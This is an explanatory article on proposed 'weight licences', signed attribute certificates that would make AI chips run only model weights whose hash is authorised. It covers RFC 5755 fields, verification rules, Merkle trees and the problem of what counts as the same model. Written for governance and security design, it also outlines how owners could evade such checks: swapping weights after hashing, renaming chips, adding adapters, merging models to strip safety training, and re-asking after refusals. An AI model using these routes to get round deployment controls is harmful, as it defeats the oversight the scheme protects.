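# Certificates that let AI chips run only authorised model weights

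## The proposal and the cryptography it rests on

A weight licence is a proposed digital permit that would control which artificial intelligence models a chip may run. In its simplest form, the chip computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It runs the model only if it finds a valid signed licence containing that hash.

No chip on sale appears to do this, but most of the parts exist, and phones have used them for years to control which software can start. Nobody has standardised the weight licence. Its name and complete design are constructed from existing standards and separate proposals.

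### Weights, hashes and signatures

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers store them in large files. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model of August 2026 whose weights anyone can download, has a base of 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). That makes 0.7 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at two. A hypothetical model of 1 TiB (2^40 bytes, about 1.1 terabytes) is therefore a realistic running example. Suppose its developer wants a licence for a fleet of five million accelerators (chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models).

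A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 32 bytes, even for the 1 TiB of weights. In hexadecimal, its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Many files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than 32-byte values. But nobody has shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a blind search would take around 2^128 attempts. A licence can therefore identify, in effect, one exact set of files by including its hash.

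Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show that the weights are authorised. The issuer shows this with a digital signature. The issuer keeps a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. From a message *m* it computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. If the signed message is "the weights with this hash may run on these chips", verification fails when someone swaps in another hash. The public key can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so it does no harm if a chip's owner reads it. But an owner who could replace it with their own public key could sign certificates for any weights.

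A certificate is a signed statement in a standard format. The familiar kind ties a public key to a name. For example, a bank's website sends a certificate showing that a key belongs to the bank's domain, and the browser checks it before displaying the page. A weight licence would instead be an attribute certificate, which grants a permission and contains no public key.

A verifier needs at least one public key that it accepts without further proof, called a trust anchor. On an iPhone, the trust anchor is the public key of Apple's root certificate authority. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor begins by running code from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents Apple fixes when the chip is made. This code, which nothing else checks, is the hardware root of trust, and it contains Apple's public key. The Boot ROM uses the key to verify that Apple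 signed the next program, iBoot, which then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. iBoot is firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. If iBoot cannot load or verify the kernel, the phone enters recovery mode, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

An accelerator would apply the same logic to weights *W* and a licence *L*:

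1. Compute *h* = Hash(*W*).
2. Find a licence *L*, with its signature *s*, that names a hash *h_L*.
3. Run the model only if Verify(*pk*, *L*, *s*) returns "yes" and *h_L* = *h*.

No published method can forge a signature or produce different weights with the same hash if the algorithms are well chosen. An attacker would more likely steal the issuer's private key, replace the public key in the chip, or tamper with the firmware so that it skips the comparison. The scheme's security therefore depends mostly on how well people guard the keys and build the hardware.

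### Why the check would sit in the chip

Developers of closed models run them on servers they control and can see what customers do with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models, whose weights are public, in this way. They can release input and output filters alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers also cannot take back a release. When outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with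 over three million downloads a month.

How much this matters depends on what the open models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of them on hacking tasks in 2026. Its results, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. One model occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Other people remove the safeguards and share the altered models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found thousands of these on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. A site can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined misuser can find a copy elsewhere.

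Some measures work before release. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which the same report rates as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. Once the files are out, the developer no longer has a server where it can place a check, but every copy still needs a machine to run on.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for enforcing AI rules through chips. Chips are physical objects, so access to them is easier to restrict than access to data and algorithms, which can easily be copied and sent around the world. A few companies dominate the supply, including NVIDIA in design and TSMC in fabrication. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting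 phones, cars or washing machines.

This shows that a check in the chip might work where others fail, but not that anyone ought to impose one. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or withdraw it. AISI itself uses them for safety research. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) likens them to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* grants that open weights will help criminals but opposes putting political effort into a ban now, arguing that governments will react fast enough once the first serious harm appears.

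That last argument fits hardware badly, because a legislature can pass a ban within weeks of a disaster but can't retrofit millions of chips in that time. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from the long lead times that research on such mechanisms cannot be purely reactive. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the think tank CNAS, estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years, and adds that the features need not be used immediately. One could accept the case for delaying policy and still want the engineering to begin, although whoever controls the unused features may be tempted to use them.

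### Two proposals from 2026

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that GPUs load a model's tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold its weights, only if a certificate shows that the model meets some safety standard. The post compares the scheme to HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Model developers would obtain certificates to get computing power, much as website owners obtain them from authorities such as Let's Encrypt to get visitors.

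The analogy describes the mechanics accurately. But a certificate authority has something definite to check before it signs, whereas nobody can yet reliably establish whether a model is safe, according to the post itself. A browser also checks certificates to protect its own user from threats like the fake bank, while a GPU would check them on behalf of someone else, perhaps against the wishes of an owner who has physical access to the machine and plenty of time to try to bypass the check.

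Because safety is hard to certify, the post proposes certifying integrity instead. GPUs would run models only as their developers first published them, presumably with some safeguards built in. Blocking all altered versions would also prevent harmless experiments by researchers and hobbyists, so the post proposes limiting the requirement to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above the capability level Anthropic calls ASL-3.

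The exemption is hard to build because a hash carries no information about what a model can do. Changing one bit of the 1 TiB model produces an unfamiliar 32-byte hash, and so does a student's homework project. A chip that runs unfamiliar weights will therefore run the altered model too, but if it blocks them, the student needs a licence. The chip could exempt models below a certain size in gigabytes, but size is only a rough guide to danger.

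The post favours putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of it. Older GPUs could still run a new model, but less efficiently. The author has built a proof of concept on SEV-SNP, an AMD technology that isolates virtual machines on a server's main processor. It demonstrates the logic of the check but does not show that a GPU can enforce it. The author considers incentives the larger problem, because NVIDIA has no obvious reason to restrict what its customers can run. Astral Codex Ten lists NVIDIA among the signatories of the July letter in favour of open weights, and Stokel-Walker notes that the company has since bought Hugging Face. It would take a law or a very large customer to change NVIDIA's incentives.

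Andre Kramer, who writes on Substack as andrekramermsc, proposes "Verified Open Weights" in response to secret AI development and the prospect of authoritarian takeover. Advanced chips would compute a cryptographic hash of a model's weights before running them, and would not run or train the model unless its weights, and any later changes to them, were openly published. Continued training would need the agreement of several parties, for example a quorum of three.

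So the same check can serve contrary policies, because the chip computes the hash and verifies the signature in the same way whatever the issuer's reason for signing. A closed model whose developer monitors every user could well earn a certificate under the LessWrong proposal, but it could not run under Kramer's because its weights are secret. Kramer's rule on its own would allow an open model that somebody has stripped of its safeguards and posted for anyone to download, which the LessWrong proposal is largely meant to prevent.

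Kramer's scheme needs an issuer, or something close to one, because a checksum cannot be used to tell whether weights are public. Some party has to vouch for that or keep a list that the chip accepts. Kramer criticises central licensing as a dangerous single point of failure. The quorum addresses this problem for training, but the everyday decision to run a model would need a solution too.

The LessWrong post's author agreed with Kramer on the hardware layer but disagreed about secrecy, citing a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in the use of its own closed model. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking pieces, and detecting the pattern required analysis across many sessions. Another reader asked about the huge risk of making all weights public. Kramer replied that other safeguards could remain in place, and that the scheme could begin much more modestly, by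 assuring people that they are using the published model.

### What exists today

That modest first step already exists as a commercial service. The hosting company Tinfoil runs open-weight models on protected hardware. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, FrasiertheLion explains that the customer's software compares a published measurement of the system and its weights with the one the server reports. The customer finds out if they differ, but the chip does not refuse to run the weights.

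Such services rely on attestation, in which a device signs a report of the hardware and software it is running. According to NVIDIA, the factory fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU, and a remote service verifies the chip's evidence before a confidential workload receives any secrets. The evidence establishes that NVIDIA made the hardware and that the firmware is authentic. The remote party, not the chip, can then refuse a suspect machine by withholding the secrets. When the weights are already public, there is no secret to withhold, so the chip itself would have to refuse to run them.

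Requiring signed code comes closer to a licence check for weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting weights, would require accelerators to verify signatures on everything they execute, down to the small programs that carry out individual operations. But weights are data, and an accelerator that runs only approved code will still process any weights it is given. A licence check would have to extend the rule from code to data. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas makes chips with a single model's weights fixed in the silicon. These chips need no licence, but they lack the flexibility that is a main reason to buy a GPU.

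CNAS judged in 2024 that AI chips had some but not all of the components for on-chip governance, and that commercial versions were not generally built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that full on-chip governance is still unavailable for most hardware. Outsiders also have trouble judging existing protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's confidential-computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

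Legislators, meanwhile, are debating whether to require checks on where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines location verification as a way to enforce export controls, and the Chip Security Act, still before the US Congress in November 2026, would require it for advanced AI chips. The bill's location rules do not govern which model a chip may run. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA's representatives said in private that of course the company could do it.

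## An attribute certificate whose holder is a hash

A chip can check a licence only if it can find the hash, the permission and the signature in the file. The obvious format to use is the attribute certificate of X.509, the international standard that also defines the certificates websites use. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010), known as RFC 5755, is a profile of that standard, meaning that it fixes which of the standard's options internet software should use for attribute certificates.

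Farrell and colleagues compare a public-key certificate to a passport and an attribute certificate to an entry visa. A passport identifies its holder and lasts a long time, while a visa typically comes from a different authority and expires sooner. Farrell and colleagues advise keeping identities and permissions in separate certificates, because the two often have different lifetimes and because the issuer that certifies an identity usually has no authority over permissions. Similar reasons apply to model weights. A published model's hash never changes, but the model's permission to run might last three months, and the developer who publishes the model may have no say in whether it gets that permission.

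### The fields

An attribute certificate consists of a body, the name of a signature algorithm, and a signature over the body. The body has nine fields, two of them optional.

The version is always v2, because an older format from 1997 is incompatible. The holder field identifies the recipient of the permission, and the issuer field contains the issuer's name. X.509 also lets issuers identify themselves by a particular certificate or by a hash, but RFC 5755 forbids this so that an issuer need not know which certificate a verifier will use to check its signature. A licensing authority could therefore renew the certificate for its key without reissuing every licence it had signed. The next field repeats the name of the signature algorithm inside the signed body, where an attacker cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

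The serial number is a positive integer of up to 20 bytes, and an issuer must never use the same one twice. The validity period has a start and an end time, both given in universal time to the second. Farrell and colleagues expect short-lived attribute certificates to last hours, compared with months for public-key certificates.

The attributes are the permissions, which the standard calls privileges. Each has a type and at least one value. The type is an object identifier, a globally unique series of numbers. For example, 2.5.4.72 stands for a role. RFC 5755 includes types for groups, roles, security clearances, account names and billing, which suit an employee who logs in to a server. None means "may run on this chip", but issuers can define their own types.

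One optional field holds an extra identifier for the issuer and is rarely needed. The other holds extensions, which describe the certificate rather than its holder. For example, an extension can list the machines that may accept the certificate, or give the place to check whether it has been withdrawn. The issuer marks each extension as critical or non-critical. A verifier must reject a certificate with a critical extension it doesn't recognise, but may ignore an unfamiliar non-critical one.

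### Three ways to name a holder

Suppose a hospital wants to give Alice, a doctor, access to patient records. Her attribute certificate could identify her in any of three ways:

- By the issuer and serial number of her public-key certificate (baseCertificateID). Alice then proves who she is with the private key that belongs to that certificate.
- By her name (entityName). This is easier to read, but the hospital has to make sure that it has the right Alice.
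- By a hash (objectDigestInfo), for example of her public key or of her whole public-key certificate.

Hashing the holder's whole certificate gives the tightest link between it and the attribute certificate. Farrell and colleagues describe a rogue certificate authority that takes the same name as a real one and issues an impostor a certificate with the same serial number as Alice's. The impostor's certificate would match a baseCertificateID meant for Alice's, but its hash would be different from hers.

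The hash form has four parts. The first is a number for the type of object: 0 for a public key, 1 for a public-key certificate and 2 for anything else, which the standard calls otherObjectTypes. The other three are an optional identifier that gives the object's type when the number is 2, the name of the hash algorithm, and the hash. To check the holder, a verifier hashes the object with the same algorithm and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.

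Both sides have to hash exactly the same bytes. Even for a public key, which is usually a few hundred bytes at most, RFC 5755 has to specify the encoding and require the hash to cover the name of the key's algorithm as well as the key. It also warns that a key copied out of a certificate can lack parameters inherited from the certificate authority, which makes the hash wrong. A model has a terabyte of numbers spread over many files, so there is much more to specify.

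### Why a weight licence needs its own profile

Section 7.3 of RFC 5755 mentions certificates that grant privileges to an executable object such as a Java class, which is a unit of compiled software. A weight licence needs almost exactly this, with a model in place of the Java class. But the same section allows only hashes of public keys and public-key certificates, and forbids the otherObjectTypes option without giving a reason. Perhaps the option seemed unnecessary for email, secure network connections and the web, which were the RFC's main intended uses.

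The ban is more a formal obstacle than a technical one. X.509 itself allows the option. In the documentation for Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, *Class AttributeCertificateHolder* describes how to create a holder from the hash of "some other object type", as long as the programmer supplies an identifier for the type. So a programmer could produce a weight licence today. But if two chip makers each invented their own version, they would probably hash different bytes and give the permission different meanings, and neither maker's chips could use the other's licences.

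A new profile would have to settle at least the following:

- Which bytes of the model the hash covers, in what order, and which hash algorithms are acceptable.
- The attribute types, and what each one permits. Running a model and training it further should probably be separate permissions.
- What a chip's name is, who sets it, and how the chip determines which groups it belongs to. RFC 5755 leaves group membership undefined.
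- Whether every licence must be limited to particular chips, and whether it can identify a chip by the chip's own certificate. X.509 allows this, but RFC 5755 doesn't. The option would be useful for GPUs such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, which have a private key from the factory, because a key is harder to fake than a name.
- Where the chip gets the time, and how it learns that an issuer has withdrawn a licence.
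- Whether an issuer can delegate. A developer that releases a new version every week might want to license its own updates. Farrell and colleagues recommend against chains of attribute certificates because they are complex to administer.

The profile would also have to make the hash form compulsory. In RFC 5755, software can conform without supporting hashes as holders at all.

### A specimen licence

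The following licence is for the 1 TiB model and its fleet of five million accelerators. The authority, the fleet and the hash are fictitious. The identifiers starting with 2.999 come from a range reserved for examples.

```
acinfo
  version                  v2
  holder
    objectDigestInfo
      digestedObjectType   2 (otherObjectTypes)
      otherObjectTypeID    2.999.1 (model weights)
      digestAlgorithm      SHA-256
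      objectDigest         6b1f0c9e 52d7a384 e0913b7f 4ca8d612
                           97f3e05b 1d6a28c4 b87e4f30 c5129ad6
  issuer                   C=XX, O=Example Licensing Authority,
                           CN=Weight Licences
  signature                RSA with SHA-256
  serialNumber             1000427
  attrCertValidityPeriod
    notBeforeTime          20270101000000Z
    notAfterTime           20270331235959Z
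  attributes
    2.999.2 (may run inference)    TRUE
  extensions
    targetInformation      critical
                           targetGroup: fleet-a.example
    authorityKeyIdentifier non-critical
                           3e7a91c4 0bd8526f e14f7093
                           a86c2d5b 90f1e347
    noRevAvail             non-critical
signatureAlgorithm         RSA with SHA-256
signatureValue             384 bytes, computed over acinfo
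```

Under this certificate, the Example Licensing Authority permits the weights with this hash to run inference (producing outputs, as opposed to further training) on any chip in fleet A during the first three months of 2027. The authority key identifier helps the chip find the right public key. The last extension, noRevAvail, means that the authority won't publish any notice of withdrawal, so the licence ends only when it expires.

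The certificate would be less than a kilobyte, around a billionth of the size of the weights. It stays this small because it targets a group of chips. Listing five million chips individually, at 30 bytes per name, would add 150 megabytes. The authority could also sign a separate licence for each chip, which would come to less than 5 gigabytes in total. That would be more work, but if somebody stole a chip, the authority could stop renewing that chip's licence and keep renewing the others.

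The licence doesn't mention any user or purpose. Anyone who controls a chip in the fleet can run the model for whatever they like.

### Checking the licence

RFC 5755 has seven rules that every valid attribute certificate must satisfy. Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a server passes the specimen and the weights to one of its accelerators. The chip would apply the rules as follows:

1. If the holder proves its identity with a public-key certificate, the verifier must check that certificate. The weights don't have one. The new profile would replace this rule with a measurement, in which the chip hashes the weights and compares the result with the hash in the licence. In practice the chip would probably do this last, because reading a terabyte takes far longer than checking a kilobyte.
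2. The signature must be correct, and so must every certificate in the chain that vouches for the issuer's key. If someone has replaced the hash or extended the end date, the licence fails here.
3. The issuer's own certificate must not rule out using its key for signatures, and it must not make the issuer a certificate authority. Farrell and colleagues want to avoid confusion between the serial numbers of the two kinds of certificate. The licensing authority would therefore need some other body, or at least a separate certificate authority, to certify its key.
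4. The verifier must directly trust the issuer to issue attribute certificates. The chip's configuration has to include the Example Licensing Authority for this purpose.
5. The time must fall within the validity period. 1 February does. The rule allows a verifier to evaluate a certificate for a time other than the present, and a chip whose owner controls the clock might do so without anyone's permission.
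6. The verifier must be among the targets. The chip checks that it belongs to fleet-a.example.
7. The verifier must reject the certificate if it contains a critical extension that the verifier doesn't support. The only critical extension here is the list of targets, which the chip has just processed.

The direct trust requirement is stricter than the rule for websites. A browser accepts a website's certificate from any authority whose chain leads back to a trusted root. On a chip, the same root might certify both the licensing authority and the team that signs firmware updates. Without direct trust, the firmware team could license models too.

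The rule on critical extensions could be awkward in a large fleet. For example, in 2028 the authority might add an extension that limits how many chips can work together on one model. If it marks the extension as critical, chips with old firmware will reject every new licence until their owners update them. If it marks the extension as non-critical, those chips will accept the licence and ignore the limit. Rejection is presumably better for a safety rule, but customers might object to having thousands of accelerators sit idle.

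A licence can pass all seven checks even if its issuer was not authorised to grant the permission it contains. Suppose the Example Licensing Authority may license inference, but only a second authority may license further training. For such cases, RFC 5755 defines an optional extension to the issuer's public-key certificate, called AAControls, which lists the attribute types that the issuer may and may not grant. Every certificate between a directly trusted certificate authority and the issuer must contain the extension, and the verifier uses only the attributes that all of them allow. So if the Example Licensing Authority added a training permission to the specimen, the chip would still run the model but would refuse to train it.

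By default, the issuer may grant any type that appears on neither list, so a list of permitted types restricts nothing unless the certificate authority also sets a field called permitUnSpecified to false. AAControls also works only on types, not on their values. If the new profile defined a single attribute called "permitted use", with the values "inference" and "training", AAControls could not separate authority over inference from authority over training. The specimen therefore uses a type that covers only inference.

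A more serious limitation is that AAControls can't restrict which models an issuer licenses, so an authority that may grant inference can grant it to any hash. A hash carries no information about the model, so nobody could write a general rule such as "only models below a certain size" or "only models from this company" in terms of hashes. A chip that trusts several authorities to license inference will therefore run any model that any one of them licenses.

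Farrell and colleagues make AAControls optional, but they still require implementers to make sure that verifiers use only attributes the issuer is trusted to grant. They suggest configuration as the likely alternative to AAControls. On a chip, this might be a short table in the firmware.

### A holder that cannot prove its identity

When Alice presents her certificate, the hospital's server can send her a random number to sign with her private key. An impostor with a copy of the certificate can't produce that signature. Weights are data and can't sign anything, so the chip can only identify them by hashing them.

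The chip has to compute the hash of the weights itself, or rely on another component that the owner can't tamper with. If the server's main processor computed the hash, a dishonest owner could make it report the hash of a licensed model and then load a different one. The chip must also run the same bytes that were hashed, because an attacker might swap the weights after the check.

Because the holder is a hash, the weights have no private key that someone could steal. However, every exact copy of the model has the same hash and therefore matches the licence, and people can copy the licence too. The licence contains nothing secret, so a developer could include it in the same download as the weights, and the owner's server would send both to the chip (Farrell and colleagues call this the "push" model). Alternatively, the chip could request the licence from the issuer or a public repository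 ("pull").

If a thief copies a closed model and its licence from a data centre, the signature will verify and the hash will match on any chip that trusts the same issuer. Under RFC 5755, any verifier may accept a certificate that has no targets, so the targeting extension is the only part of the licence that ties the model to particular machines.

Even then, the certificate restricts the weights only on machines that check it. Farrell and colleagues write that an "(honest)" verifier must reject a certificate meant for others, but an older accelerator without a licence check will run the stolen weights, and so will one whose owner has disabled the check.

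Targeting also depends on the chip's name. RFC 5755 assumes that a machine can tell which groups it belongs to. In its example, a certificate is targeted at the group "PRINTERS", and the verifier knows whether it is a printer. That assumption is weaker here because the thief has a strong motive to rename a chip so that it appears to belong to fleet A. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to fix the name permanently in the hardware or link it to the chip's factory key, and somebody would have to keep track of changes in ownership.

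### How it differs from more familiar credentials

A criminal who copies a public-key certificate, such as the one for a bank's website, gains nothing, because the private key is still on the bank's servers. The weight licence has no such protection, but it needs less, because a copy permits only the same model on the same group of chips.

Code signatures, such as Apple's on the iPhone's system software, are much closer. An issuer could sign the hash of a model in the same way, which would probably be enough if it only wanted to approve or reject the model permanently for all chips. An attribute certificate adds terms that specify the permitted use, machines and dates. The issuer can change these terms by signing a new kilobyte-sized certificate, without touching the terabyte of weights, and several authorities can license the same model on different terms. Attaching such terms to a code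 signature would effectively make it an attribute certificate.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. Many online services use them to keep people logged in. The weight licence resembles a bearer token in that the chip doesn't check who is running the model. But the licence is useless without the right weights, so its issuer can publish it on a website, whereas anyone could use a published bearer token.

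A product key is the code a customer types in to activate software, and it shows that somebody has paid. The software itself usually checks the key, so a pirate who can alter the software can remove the check. A model's licence is checked by the chip, and altering the weights would only change their hash and make the licence invalid.

### Thales's tickets for stored keys

At least one company, Thales, sells hardware that accepts attribute certificates with this kind of holder. Its hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys and use them on request without revealing them. A bank might limit a key in such a module to 10,000 signatures, or let it work only until the end of the year. Once the bank has locked the key's settings, it needs a signed "ticket" to change these limits. Thales' *Attribute Certificate* defines the ticket as an attribute certificate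 under RFC 3281, the predecessor of RFC 5755. The ticket's holder is a hash whose type is otherObjectTypes, which RFC 5755 forbids.

Thales' *Key Management* explains how to use one:

1. On the machine with the key, a developer asks for the digest (the hash) that identifies the key.
2. The developer sends the digest to a master machine, which has a signing key.
3. The master machine creates a ticket with the digest and the new limits, and signs it.
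4. The developer sends the ticket back and presents it to the module, which changes the limits.

According to Thales' *CKM SET ATTRIBUTES*, the module verifies the ticket using a trust anchor, a certificate stored with the key whose settings the ticket would change, so different keys in one module can have different administrators. Thales' *Additional Attribute Types* warns that if someone locks a key's settings without adding such a certificate, no ticket can ever change them. The tool described in Thales' *ctlimits* makes tickets valid for one day by default. A ticket can also replace the administrator's certificate, so the holder of the old signing key can hand over to the holder of a new one without anyone opening the device.

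This is good evidence that specialised hardware can process such certificates, and that the ban in RFC 5755 hasn't stopped a manufacturer from using the format. It is weaker evidence that the same would work for AI models. A security module is a small, slow-changing device that its owner buys to enforce limits, while the owner of an accelerator may want to escape them. The module can also control copying. When a user copies a key with a usage limit, the Thales module deletes the original, since otherwise the copy would double the remaining uses. Nobody can do that with weights already on thousands of hard drives, so a licence for "1,000 runs" would need some way to add up the runs on different chips.

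The tickets also identify their holder differently. The digest covers the serial number and label of the module's storage area, and the label and ID of the key, but not the key's value. It is a hashed address, so replacing the key with another that has the same label and ID wouldn't change the digest. This is acceptable inside a module that controls what is stored where, and the serial number ties the ticket to one device. But anyone can give a file of weights any name, so a weight licence has to hash the weights themselves.

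## What counts as the same model

To hash a model, a chip needs an encoding rule, *E*, that turns the model into a single string of bytes. Two artifacts *A* and *B* count as the same model if Hash(*E*(*A*)) = Hash(*E*(*B*)). In practice, this requires *E*(*A*) and *E*(*B*) to be identical in every byte.

The choice of *E* determines which changes make a model count as different. The simplest rule joins the files in a given order, so swapping two files changes the hash. Another rule hashes a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. The manifest in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also includes each file's path, so renaming a file changes the result even if every weight stays the same. A more tolerant rule would ignore how the model is divided into files, sort its arrays of numbers by name, and write out each one in a fixed layout. The hash would then stay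 the same if the files were renamed or repackaged, but the chip would need more complicated software and would have to trust it.

The hash should also cover the model's tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input, and its configuration files, because changing these can change the model's answers without touching the weights. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection, because separately signed parts can become inconsistent with each other.

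### Six hard cases

| Change | Hash | Behaviour | What a regulator would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file format or file order | Changes under most encodings | Same | The old licence still applies |
| Quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely) | Changes | Slightly different, more so at 4 bits | A quick approval |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Changes | Anything from a new tone to no safeguards | A new review |
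| Adapter loaded beside unchanged weights | Stays the same for the main weights | As with fine-tuning | A review of the adapter |
| Merge of two models | Changes | A blend that is hard to predict | A new review, even if both parents have licences |
| One altered bit | Changes | Usually the same, occasionally broken | Refusal, since an intact copy is easy to get |

Even converting a model to another file format can rearrange its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that works out a model's parentage from its weights. The converter that produces GGUF files, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders rows in some matrices of Llama-type models, and the tool had to allow for this. An encoding that only sorted the arrays by name would therefore give the converted model a new hash.

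Quantisation changes almost every stored number, but only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the 16-bit original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Quantisation has a more visible effect on behaviour. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 fixed questions and measured the overlap between the words that each model's late layers favoured. The overlap with the original was 0.92 after 8-bit quantisation and 0.82 to 0.85 after 4-bit quantisation. The most similar pair of different models in the comparison pool scored 0.81, so the 4-bit copies could only just be told apart from different models.

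Fine-tuning, like quantisation, barely changes the weights. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the fine-tuned models that people merge typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more with one another. If a licence covered any weights sufficiently close to the approved ones, a tolerance loose enough for every harmless 4-bit copy could easily admit a fine-tune that removes the model's safeguards. An exact hash at least excludes both, and the issuer can then license the common quantised versions one by one. If the conversion is deterministic, the issuer can repeat it on the approved weights and confirm that it produces the same file, which takes much less work than a new review. The issuer might still want to rerun a few tests on the 4-bit version.

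Adapters create the opposite problem, because they can change a model's behaviour without changing its hash. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the chip computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, then *W* contains 67 million numbers and the adapter 131,072, or 0.2% as many. The operator can keep the adapter in a separate file, and a chip that hashes only *W* will still compute the approved hash. If the operator instead adds *BA* to *W* permanently, the hash changes, although the model gives the same answers as with the separate adapter, apart from rounding. A licence therefore has to cover everything the chip uses as a weight, including adapters.

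People usually merge models by taking a weighted average of their matrices. Some methods instead start from a base model *B* and add a multiple of the difference between each fine-tuned model *Wᵢ* and the base, giving *B* + Σ λ*ᵢ*(*Wᵢ* − *B*). The multipliers λ*ᵢ* can be negative, which subtracts what a fine-tune added. Someone might use this to remove the safety training from an approved model by merging only approved models, so the licences of the original models shouldn't extend to the merged one.

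Altering one bit of a model's weights is usually harmless, because it changes one of hundreds of billions of numbers by a tiny amount. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36, which could ruin the output. The hash changes in both cases, so comparing hashes can't show whether an alteration is harmless.

### Checking a terabyte in pieces

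A single hash of the 1 TiB model is awkward because the chip has to read the whole model before it can confirm any of it. SHA-256 also works through its input 64 bytes at a time, and each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. At 2 gigabytes per second, a reasonable assumption for a modern processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions, hashing the model would take about nine minutes.

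A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes both limitations. The issuer builds one as follows:

1. Cut the model into blocks of 4 MiB (2^22 bytes). As 1 TiB is 2^40 bytes, this gives 2^18, or 262,144, blocks.
2. Hash each block. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
3. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 131,072 new hashes.
4. Repeat until only one hash remains. This takes 18 rounds, and the last hash is the root.

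The licence contains only the root. To check one block, a chip hashes it, joins the result with the hash of the neighbouring block, and hashes the pair. It then joins this result with the neighbouring hash one level up, hashes that pair, and so on for 18 levels. If the final hash matches the root in the licence, the block is genuine and in the right place. The chip needs 18 hashes from outside, a total of 576 bytes at 32 bytes each. These can come from an untrusted source, because a wrong hash would lead to a wrong root.

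The blocks are independent, so 64 cores could hash the model in under nine seconds if the storage could keep up. It probably couldn't, because a single fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second takes over two and a half minutes to read the model, regardless of the number of cores. That delay seems tolerable for a server that loads a model and runs it for days, but not for one that swaps models every few minutes.

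Smaller blocks would let a chip check less data at a time, but they need more hashes. With blocks of 4 KiB, the block hashes alone would take up 8 GiB, compared with 8 MiB for blocks of 4 MiB. The profile for weight licences would have to fix the block size and how to treat a short final block, because a different choice gives a different root. It should also make the chip hash blocks differently from pairs of hashes, for example by putting a 0 before a block and a 1 before a pair. Otherwise someone might pass off a pair of hashes as a block of weights.

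Tinfoil's hosting service already uses a hash tree for model weights. A basic attestation report covers the machine as it started, before the weights load from disk (Tinfoil 2026). The company's tool Modelwrap packages the weights as a read-only disk volume and computes the tree's root. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the root is part of the published configuration, and the protected system rejects any volume that doesn't match it. The Linux kernel feature dm-verity checks every read. The attestation report thus covers both the expected hash and the code that enforces it. These checks run on the server's main processor, so an accelerator would still have to trust that processor or repeat the checks itself.

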